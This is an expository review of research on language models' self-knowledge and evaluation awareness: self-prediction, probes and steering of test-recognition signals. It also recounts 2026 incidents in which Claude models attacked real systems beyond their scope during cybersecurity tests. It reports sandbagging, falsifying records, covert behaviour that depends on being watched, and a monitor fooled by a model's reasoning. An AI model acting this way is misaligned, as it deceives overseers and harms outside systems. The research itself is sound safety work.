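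A model's account is more likely to be accurate if it comes before the answer, because the answer can then depend on it. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

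### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also explain something correctly and then not act on that explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with giving models the tests we give people, using a poem in which GPT-4o failed to follow an ABAB rhyme scheme and paired "out" with "soft".

A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. More exactly, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually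 hold. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is as small as possible and

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

The guarantee holds only for interpretations in $F_h$. A model may misunderstand a concept in a way no person does, pass the keystone and still get other questions wrong. The researchers call those wrong answers *potemkins*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

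Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged about 28% of the examples they were shown, where guessing would misjudge 50%. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a blog post, objects that nobody gave people the same tasks, though its author guesses that people would do better.

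In a further test, the models produced an example of a concept (or a deliberate non-example) and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its original answer about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's did so only about 2% of the time, although it had failed 39% of the production tasks in the main benchmark. The tasks were not identical, but the results suggest that GPT-4o could often recognise mistakes it had just made, while R1 more often judged its own mistakes to be correct.

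Queloz and Beckmann dispute that this is only an illusion of understanding. They argue that GPT-4o had some real knowledge of rhyme, because it recognised that its own words did not rhyme, but that this knowledge did not sufficiently control the writing of the poem. Their explanation fits GPT-4o better than R1. Even for GPT-4o it is one of several possibilities, because they accept that behaviour alone can't show whether the model had any mechanism for applying the rhyme scheme.

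In at least one other model, knowledge of rhyme does control the writing. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit", and it then ended the line with that word. When the researchers removed "rabbit" from the model's internal values, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of experiment could show what went wrong in GPT-4o's poem.

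Zhang (2025) is more pessimistic in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, even though it could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang attributes such failures to how language models are designed and trained. On this account, models learn to describe a procedure and to carry it out through separate pathways, nothing in training connects the two, and the MLPs can only approximate exact operations. Zhang therefore expects the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out to persist in larger models unless their design changes.

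Claude's explanation in the example counts against this, because it used the same two numbers as an illustration and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger. Claude succeeded at the comparison in one context and failed in another, which looks more like a failure to activate or apply a mechanism than an inability. Small transformers can also learn exact addition, as Quirke and colleagues' verified network did. Zhang's evidence for separate pathways comes partly from t-SNE, a method of drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, which Zhang acknowledges may miss relevant structure.

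### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Safety researchers usually care less about how a model did a sum than about what it will do in future, such as whether it will lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict this about themselves. They used nine evaluations and twelve versions of models from six labs. (There were nine underlying models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning.)

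In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers an exam question correctly, a user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each exam subject. They then ask the model to predict these rates and calculate the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that the predictions don't help identify which subjects have higher rates. The other evaluations cover behaviours such as discrimination, cheating for points, lying under pressure and blackmail.

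These are the average correlations for the main methods:

| Basis of the prediction | Who or what the prediction comes from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | A different model, Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
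| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | An average, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

Plain self-report is almost useless here, partly because models often predicted 0% for every condition, which scores zero because it doesn't rank the conditions. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject. Rewording the question in slang, or letting models report a behaviour indirectly, improved the answers of only individual models.

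Showing the models the exact items helped, and it helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The figure for the general question was slightly higher (+0.28 versus +0.24), but the difference is within the margin of error.

The +0.53 for other models' behaviour isn't a fair target for self-report, because it uses real measurements from the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

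$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 0.56. For accuracy on exam subjects it was only about 0.04, because models do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 in an evaluation where the model works for an airline and a customer presses it to break company policy. That left a lot of room for self-knowledge, but plain self-report reached only +0.01. That figure is rough, since each model's score rests on seven conditions.

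### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without using any information specific to itself. If most AI assistants give in to users 30% of the time, and every model estimates its own rate at 30%, most of the estimates will be about right. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ran several controls in addition to the question about AI agents in general.

One study compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of every model tested. If the predictions reflected self-knowledge, they should have matched the model's own behaviour better than that of the other models. When the models could see the exact items, their predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

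In another control, six models read records of their own and each other's behaviour and predicted the rest of that behaviour. The records were useful, but the models did no better with their own (+0.24) than with the others' (+0.25).

After the researchers accounted for what other models' behaviour could predict, the item-based self-predictions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's behaviour, mostly because of the discrimination and sycophancy evaluations. This is consistent with some self-knowledge, but the correlation may instead come from the model reading the test items in a way the other models' average doesn't capture, which would not require knowledge of itself. The researchers also found no relationship between how a model's answers about itself differed from its answers about AI in general and how it actually differed from other models.

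Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at plain self-report. The difference was +0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

The study's correlations measure only whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave more often. They don't measure whether it can correctly report being more sycophantic than other models, which is an easier question and often a more useful one. In the longer agent tasks, the item-based method showed models only the opening situation, so they also had to predict how a long interaction would unfold. Several frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations, which left no variation to predict, and the researchers could not tell whether those models had recognised the tests. They also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

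The researchers wrote down their main claims before looking at the final test data, which makes the negative results more credible. Most of these claims held up, including the claim that asking about AI in general works as well as asking about the model itself. Earlier results had suggested that self-knowledge was concentrated in two evaluations, but the final data did not show this pattern.

### The flattering "I would not"

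Models consistently gave more favourable answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. When asked about getting exam answers right, they gave themselves higher rates.

Models may also answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but answer a question about AI agents with an estimate of frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general.

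Describing misconduct more explicitly could lower a model's estimate of how often it would engage in it. On average, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would cheat for points 75% of the time when it saw only a general description of the behaviour. Its prediction fell to zero when the description stated that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

A model's flattering answer about itself can be more accurate than its less flattering answer about AI agents. Given a general description of the cheating evaluation, models understated their own rate by only 2 percentage points on average, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high. Across most of the harmful behaviours, though, models understated their own rates by more than 2 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their main findings.

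Observing a model predicts some behaviour better than asking it what it would do. To predict how models would act in scenarios that tempt them to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, the researchers had another model write new scenarios from a general description and measured what the tested models did in them. These measurements predicted behaviour in the original scenarios at +0.56, compared with +0.19 for self-report. In most of the other evaluations, the new scenarios were poor predictors.

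### Training a model to know itself

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about their own behaviour by fine-tuning them on records of how each had answered yes-or-no questions. They then asked the models to predict their tendency to say yes on new kinds of question. All four improved, but the training also changed how they answered. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions then correlated more strongly with its behaviour before the training (0.95) than afterwards (0.85), so it had partly learned to describe its earlier behaviour.

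The models also learned only a narrow skill. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a method from Binder and colleagues that trains a model to predict a feature of its own next response, such as the second word. Binder and colleagues had taken the method's success as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. But its self-reports in the main evaluations hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19.

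Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for this. When a model reads a prompt, its internal values may already contain information about the response it is about to give, and training only has to connect this information to the model's self-report. How often a model gives in to users across thousands of conversations follows from its weights but isn't represented in any single pass. Training can then only add a stored fact such as "I do this 30% of the time", which won't extend to other behaviours and goes out of date when the behaviour changes. They present this as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models to test it.

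### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best evidence for accurate self-description comes from behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and found that the models could describe these behaviours, although no training example had asked them to. For instance, a model trained only to choose risky gambles might call itself bold. A general theory of AI assistants can't explain such a description, because the description changes with the model's training.

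*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that training a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough for a model to describe its new behaviour. The adapter is a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged and can change a layer's output along only one direction. Adding a single steering vector reproduced the whole effect. The vectors differed between kinds of behaviour, so the researchers did not find one general mechanism for self-awareness.

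This suggests how a model could describe itself accurately without observing itself. If one direction in the residual stream makes both risky choices and the word "bold" more probable, the behaviour and the description have the same cause. Behaviour that emerges from many mechanisms, each active in different situations, may share no single cause with the model's description of it. That could explain why the same kind of model is poor at predicting the subjects on which it will give in to a user.

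Anthropic's introspection experiments, which Jack Lindsey published in 2025, tested whether a model has access to its current internal values. The researchers planted a known concept in these values, much as in steering, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The most capable models noticed and named the concept only some of the time. Blandfort and Pawar point out that more capable models did better at this task, whereas they found no such trend when models described their behaviour across situations. The two findings are compatible, because a planted concept is present in the forward pass that produces the report, while a general tendency is not.

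Other experiments avoid self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 17 models with two games. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose ability it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. To check this, Ackerman recorded each model's answers to all the questions before the game.

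Many models delegated more when they were likely to be wrong, but they also relied heavily on signs of difficulty that any reader could see. After Ackerman controlled for those signs, the correlations between the models' internal uncertainty and their choices reached about 0.5 at most. An earlier report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that some models delegated too much or too little overall, which hid part of what they could detect.

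In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again, is told that its previous answer was wrong and has to give a different one. It doesn't see the previous answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so the researchers compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its previous answer had been lost.

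Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but they could have done this by guessing, picking something implausible or answering more randomly. GPT-4o seems to have done none of these on factual questions. When it changed its answer, it chose the option it had originally rated second most probable 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three, and its answers became less random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all of Ackerman's checks on both sets of questions. Ackerman thinks post-training plays a key role, and can't rule out that it taught models facts about what they know.

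Both games test whether a model uses information about itself to decide what to do next, which self-reports can't show. A model might delegate the right questions without being able to say why, or speak fluently about its uncertainty and still delegate the wrong ones.

Some studies have found that what models say about their preferences or values predicts their choices in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite five from 2025 and 2026, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, as well as several that found persistent gaps between what models say and do. They object that neither set of studies compared its results with predictions made without consulting the model. If every assistant would state the same preference, that statement can still help predict a choice, but it can't help anyone decide which of two models to trust.

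### When is a self-description about this particular model?

The same control can help with any self-description. Researchers can ask other models the same question about themselves, and ask the original model about AI assistants in general. If all the answers agree, the description may still be true, but we could have got the same description without that model. If the model's answer about itself differs, it might reflect something specific to that model, and measuring its behaviour can show whether the difference is real.

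The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. A model can correctly say that it is a language model and has no body from general knowledge about language models, or because its developer taught it to say so. Such knowledge may be important for safety, but it doesn't show that the model can observe its own mechanisms.

A model's description of itself is more likely to carry specific information when what it describes is present in the forward pass that produces the description, as the model's uncertainty about a question can be, or when training has given the behaviour and the description a common cause. Even a description of a recent computation can be wrong. Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, which is the textbook method and not the one it had just used. A claim like "I would never deceive a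 user" is even harder to get right, because it covers countless situations that are not in front of the model.

When a model writes "this looks like a test", it is describing the text it is reading, so the information behind the remark could well be present when the model writes it. The remark is therefore more likely to be accurate than a promise about future conduct. But even an accurate remark doesn't show that the same information guides what the model does. GPT-4o correctly said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme after it had already written a poem that needed them to rhyme.

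## When a model says it is being tested or trained, does that change what it does?

If a model writes "this looks like a test" and then refuses a harmful request, the sentence and the refusal could be connected in three ways.

1. The statement drives the action. The sentence, now part of the model's input, pushes it towards refusing.
2. One internal signal drives both. Something in the prompt activates an *internal awareness signal*, meaning information about the situation that researchers can read from the model's internal values. This signal makes the sentence more likely and, separately, makes the refusal more likely.
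3. The statement is a learned phrase. The model has picked up the habit of writing it after certain requests, and would have refused anyway.

A driver who sees a speed camera may say "camera" and brake. Seeing the camera causes both, so the driver would brake without saying anything. But if a passenger shouts "camera" and a driver who hasn't seen it brakes, the word alone was enough. Researchers can run both experiments on a model:

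| Explanation | If researchers change only the statement | If they change only the internal signal and keep the text the same |
|---|---|---|
| The statement drives the action | The action changes | The action stays the same |
| One signal drives both | The action stays the same | The action changes |
| The statement is a learned phrase | The action stays the same | The action stays the same |

The first two explanations can both be partly true, because contributions add up inside a transformer. Most steering experiments let the model write freely after a signal inside it is altered. If the model then acts differently, the cause could be the altered signal or the new sentences it led the model to write.

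Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. "Awareness" here refers to what the model states or represents, whether or not the model is conscious.

### Signals without statements

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured internal signals and statements separately in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that gave the same task in two settings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer, the probe's direction is the average difference between the model's internal values on the two versions.

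They then checked whether this direction could separate real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7, while random directions scored about 0.5. Picking the best layer slightly inflates the score, and the direction did worse than chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

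The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 scored each output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0.

| Model | Outputs with any sign of stated awareness | Largest rise in average score after steering |
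|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | irregular |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | about 0.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | not tested |

The probe was also a poor predictor of which outputs would contain a statement. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

That figure looks smaller than it is, because the statements are so rare. Suppose a probe ranked the outputs perfectly, with every output that mentions a test above every output that doesn't. If a share $p$ of the outputs mentions a test, the rank correlation would still only be about:

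$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, with $p$ = 0.061, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B. A comparison with random directions avoids this problem, and in four of the six models, a random direction matched the statements at least as well as the probe did. But all the questions in this comparison came from a benchmark, and the probe had only been shown to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary conversations.

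Steering towards the test side of the direction still made statements about being tested more common. In Qwen3-8B, the average score rose by about 1.5, so a typical output contained at least a hint of awareness that it was being tested. The larger Qwen model sometimes returned nothing. At the highest strengths, the added vector was about as large as the model's average activation vector. As with the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude, this shows that the direction can produce such statements, but not that it normally does. The experiment measured only what the models said, so it doesn't show whether their actions changed.

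Statements that a model is being tested are also hard to count. When Heidari and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, it found signs of awareness in 57 to 67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models. The researchers then read 80 outputs, drawn from four models, that had scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second. Only four of the 80 explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed a role or instructions given in the prompt.

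### Do the probes detect tests or just exam questions?

Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with standard instructions and lettered options, so a probe that seems to detect testing might only be detecting this format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and purpose separately. Linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard benchmark format and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

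Heidari and colleagues reply that they built their probe from pairs matched for style, length and topic, which makes the direction less likely to represent format. But they evaluated it on MASK questions and ChatGPT conversations, which differ in all three. One of their own results also fits poorly with the idea of a general test signal. When they averaged the probe's score over the whole prompt in Nemotron3-49B, the middle-layer scores separated the two sources but placed the MASK questions on the "real user" side.

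A prompt's format is evidence of a test, and a model could sensibly use it. But a probe can detect the format in the model's internal values even if the model never treats it as a sign of being tested. To check a probe properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model itself recognised as tests.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises a test. The model rarely mentions the test in its reasoning. The researchers applied ten linear probes and two other families of tools to the model's activations from before the sign, but none reliably predicted whether it would appear.

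The model added the sign mostly to exam-like questions. With no special instructions, it added the sign to 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to 8% of ordinary conversations. It never added it to requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation, it added the sign to 94% of HarmBench requests. The model could therefore treat harmful requests as a test, but did not do so based on the requests alone.

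Counting how often a model says it is being tested can't replace these tools, because a model may stop mentioning tests without recognising fewer of them. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned only 2.3% of the tests unprompted, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may not have considered whether some of these interactions were tests until it was asked.

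### The same awareness can push behaviour either way

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested how reasoning about being tested affects harmful actions. They wrote 150 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the target was real or made up, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". They then altered three open models to strengthen or weaken an internal direction associated with reasoning about tests. This changed the models' statements as intended. On one set of prompts, QwQ-32B's reasoning normally mentioned being tested 18% of the time, which fell to 1% when the direction was weakened and rose to 58% when it was strengthened.

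The models carried out this share of the harmful tasks:

| Model | Target | Less awareness | Unaltered | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Made up | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 42% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Made up | 68% | 38% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9% | 12% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Made up | 15% | 21% | 40% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen took more harmful actions when they were more aware of being tested, whereas reducing that awareness in Qwen3 roughly doubled its harmful actions. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that awareness of a test can make a model ignore consequences or try to please the examiner, and that in Qwen3 it had been limiting harmful actions. Both explanations are plausible, because believing it is being tested can give a model a reason to refuse, if the examiner is checking for refusals, or to comply,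 if nobody will get hurt.

Another possible explanation for Qwen3's result is that altering the model damaged its refusals in general. Harmful actions increased whichever way the researchers altered it, though only slightly in one direction. The researchers also found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of prompts, where an AI judge decided whether the model had complied. Because the models wrote new reasoning after each alteration, the experiment can't separate the effect of the internal signal from the effect of the statements.

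### Changing the statement, then the signal

Editing a model's written reasoning tests more directly whether such statements affect its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) did this with OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3, which occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing evaluation awareness from the reasoning made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common. This is good evidence that the statement itself has some effect, although the edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write.

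Heidari and colleagues' review of interventions on stated awareness describes conflicting results. In open reasoning models, stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, while in Kimi K2.5 it caused more refusals.

In experiments described in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations associated with recognising artificial situations. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some of the tests. This fits the second explanation, but suppressing a representation can also change what a model writes, and it may affect other things besides awareness.

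*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) tried nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, an open model that often recognises tests. Four came from Claude model cards, but only one of those worked on Kimi, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. A new method could raise or lower awareness but reduced harmful behaviour either way, so the change in awareness can't explain that reduction.

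### Models trained to write type hints only when tested

Behaviour such as blackmail is rare and has many causes, so some researchers train a harmless habit into a model and study that instead. One such habit is adding *type hints*, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value something is. In `def double(n: int)`, the hint "int" means that `n` should be a whole number. Hints are easy to count and usually don't change what the program does.

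In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints during tests but not in ordinary use. They found that steering could suppress the model's evaluation awareness and make it act during a test as if it were in ordinary use.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) asked whether such a model can respond to being tested without mentioning the test. They compared how often two trained models used type hints in test-like and ordinary settings, counting only responses whose reasoning contained no detected mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used hints more often in the test-like settings, by 7.0 percentage points, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model did so by 65.3 points.

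In these models, something other than the statement must carry information about the setting from the prompt to the code. Probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding could still tell the settings apart in these outputs, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5. That makes a general signal more plausible than one tied to the look of coding problems. It doesn't contradict the failure of Donnelly and colleagues' probes, which had the different and possibly harder task of predicting whether the model would recognise a particular prompt as a test, whatever its source.

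A model's statement that it is being tested can still add to the effect of the signal. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also studied a model trained to behave differently in tests. Steering the model's representation of the situation increased the test behaviour without a proportional increase in statements about being tested. Further experiments indicated that stating awareness reinforces the change in behaviour. This looks like a mixture of the first two explanations, in which the signal affects the action both directly and through the statement it produces.

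The researchers created the link between tests and behaviour in all these models, so the results show that such a link is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### How training changes the statements

OLMo 3 is useful for studying where the statements come from, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage produces the "Think" model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

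Heidari and colleagues found stated awareness in this share of outputs on MASK questions:

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

They also cite measurements with a sharper pattern, in which the models made almost no such statements during pretraining, many more after SFT, fewer after DPO, and more again during reinforcement learning. Lengthening only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled the rate. On the MASK questions, DPO reduced these statements only in the smaller model.

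A probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base models, using an internal direction. SFT turned this direction somewhat, leaving a similarity to the original of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, where 1 means identical. The direction then hardly moved, with similarities of at least 0.998 between the later stages. Yet the 32B model's statements about being tested rose by more than 50% in the last stage. Training can therefore change how often a model mentions tests while the direction that separates tests from conversations stays almost the same, although the strength of the signal could still have changed.

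Some of the rise after SFT is probably imitation. The SFT example answers contain remarks about being tested, particularly on safety questions, and a model can learn to write such remarks as it learns any other phrase. This supports the third explanation as an account of where the words come from, but a phrase learned by imitation can still affect what the model does once it is in the text.

Imitation doesn't fully explain why models say they are being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that didn't include alignment tests in the training. When o3 was evaluated on alignment tests over the course of this stage, the share in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

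The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. Its behaviour did not follow in any consistent way. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Metagaming increased there during the training stage, but the rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. Two other scenarios changed between the end of that stage and the model's release:

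| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose when a high score would block release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both scenarios, thinking about oversight and behaving badly rose or fell together. If thoughts of being watched always restrained the model, we would expect one to rise as the other fell. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the fall in the first scenario means that the model now has better reasons for its behaviour or has stopped writing the old ones down. It also notes that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

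### "This is a simulation"

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models' false belief that the systems were part of the tests. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

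In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the signs, but the earlier text seems to have affected how it read them.

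The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model now said that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, as it had without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

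The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Each step adds text that continues the attack, and Anthropic suspects that the resulting tendency to continue also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic found some sign of a mismatch between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it represents internally. Of 234 steps in which the reasoning called the environment simulated, 19% had internal values that one of Anthropic's tools described as representing something real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

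In contrast to Mythos 5, a firm statement about whether the situation was real controlled the actions of an unreleased research model. The model had broken into several outside systems, then stopped when it noticed the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of runs with a neutral opening. The difference from Mythos 5 may be partly due to wording, because the signs given to Mythos 5 mostly led it to say only that the target might be real.

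Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, because it treated the company as within the scope of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of runs without the evidence to 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it treated the attack as permitted, so a prediction based only on whether it recognised the company as real would have been wrong.

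Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had said that the environment was simulated. Saying this may have led them to treat the action as permitted, but the environment was in fact simulated, so the same cues could have led to both the statement and the action.

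The statements did affect one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

### Thoughts about training

Models sometimes write about being trained as well as tested. OpenAI found that they may use words like "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. In the scenario about falsifying records, for example, the model discussed how "the evaluation" might score its answer and then what "the training environment" might look for, so it is hard to tell whether the model thinks it is being tested or trained. OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well mainly because of what it thinks training rewards, it is unclear how it will behave in ordinary use.

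When a model writes a thought about being trained, it can be as hard to tell whether the thought affected what the model did as it is with a remark about being tested. Suppose a model in training has to choose between the answer it believes is right and the one it thinks it is expected to give. It writes that giving the expected answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. It then dismisses this thought but still gives the expected answer.

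The thought may have affected the choice even though the model wrote that it was setting the thought aside. But training rewards expected answers, so the model might have learned to give this one even without the thought. Rerunning the episode many times with the thought removed would help separate these explanations. If the model then gave its own answer more often, the thought probably affected the choice.

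## What does the mixture mean for predicting when awareness will drive action?

Suppose a model recognises a safety test and behaves well. To predict what it will do in ordinary use, we need to know how often that recognition settles its actions, and which actions it leads to. In a situation $s$, the chance of an action is a sum over the model's mechanisms:

$$P(\text{action}\mid s)=\sum_m P(m\text{ in control}\mid s)\times P(\text{action}\mid m\text{ in control},\,s)$$

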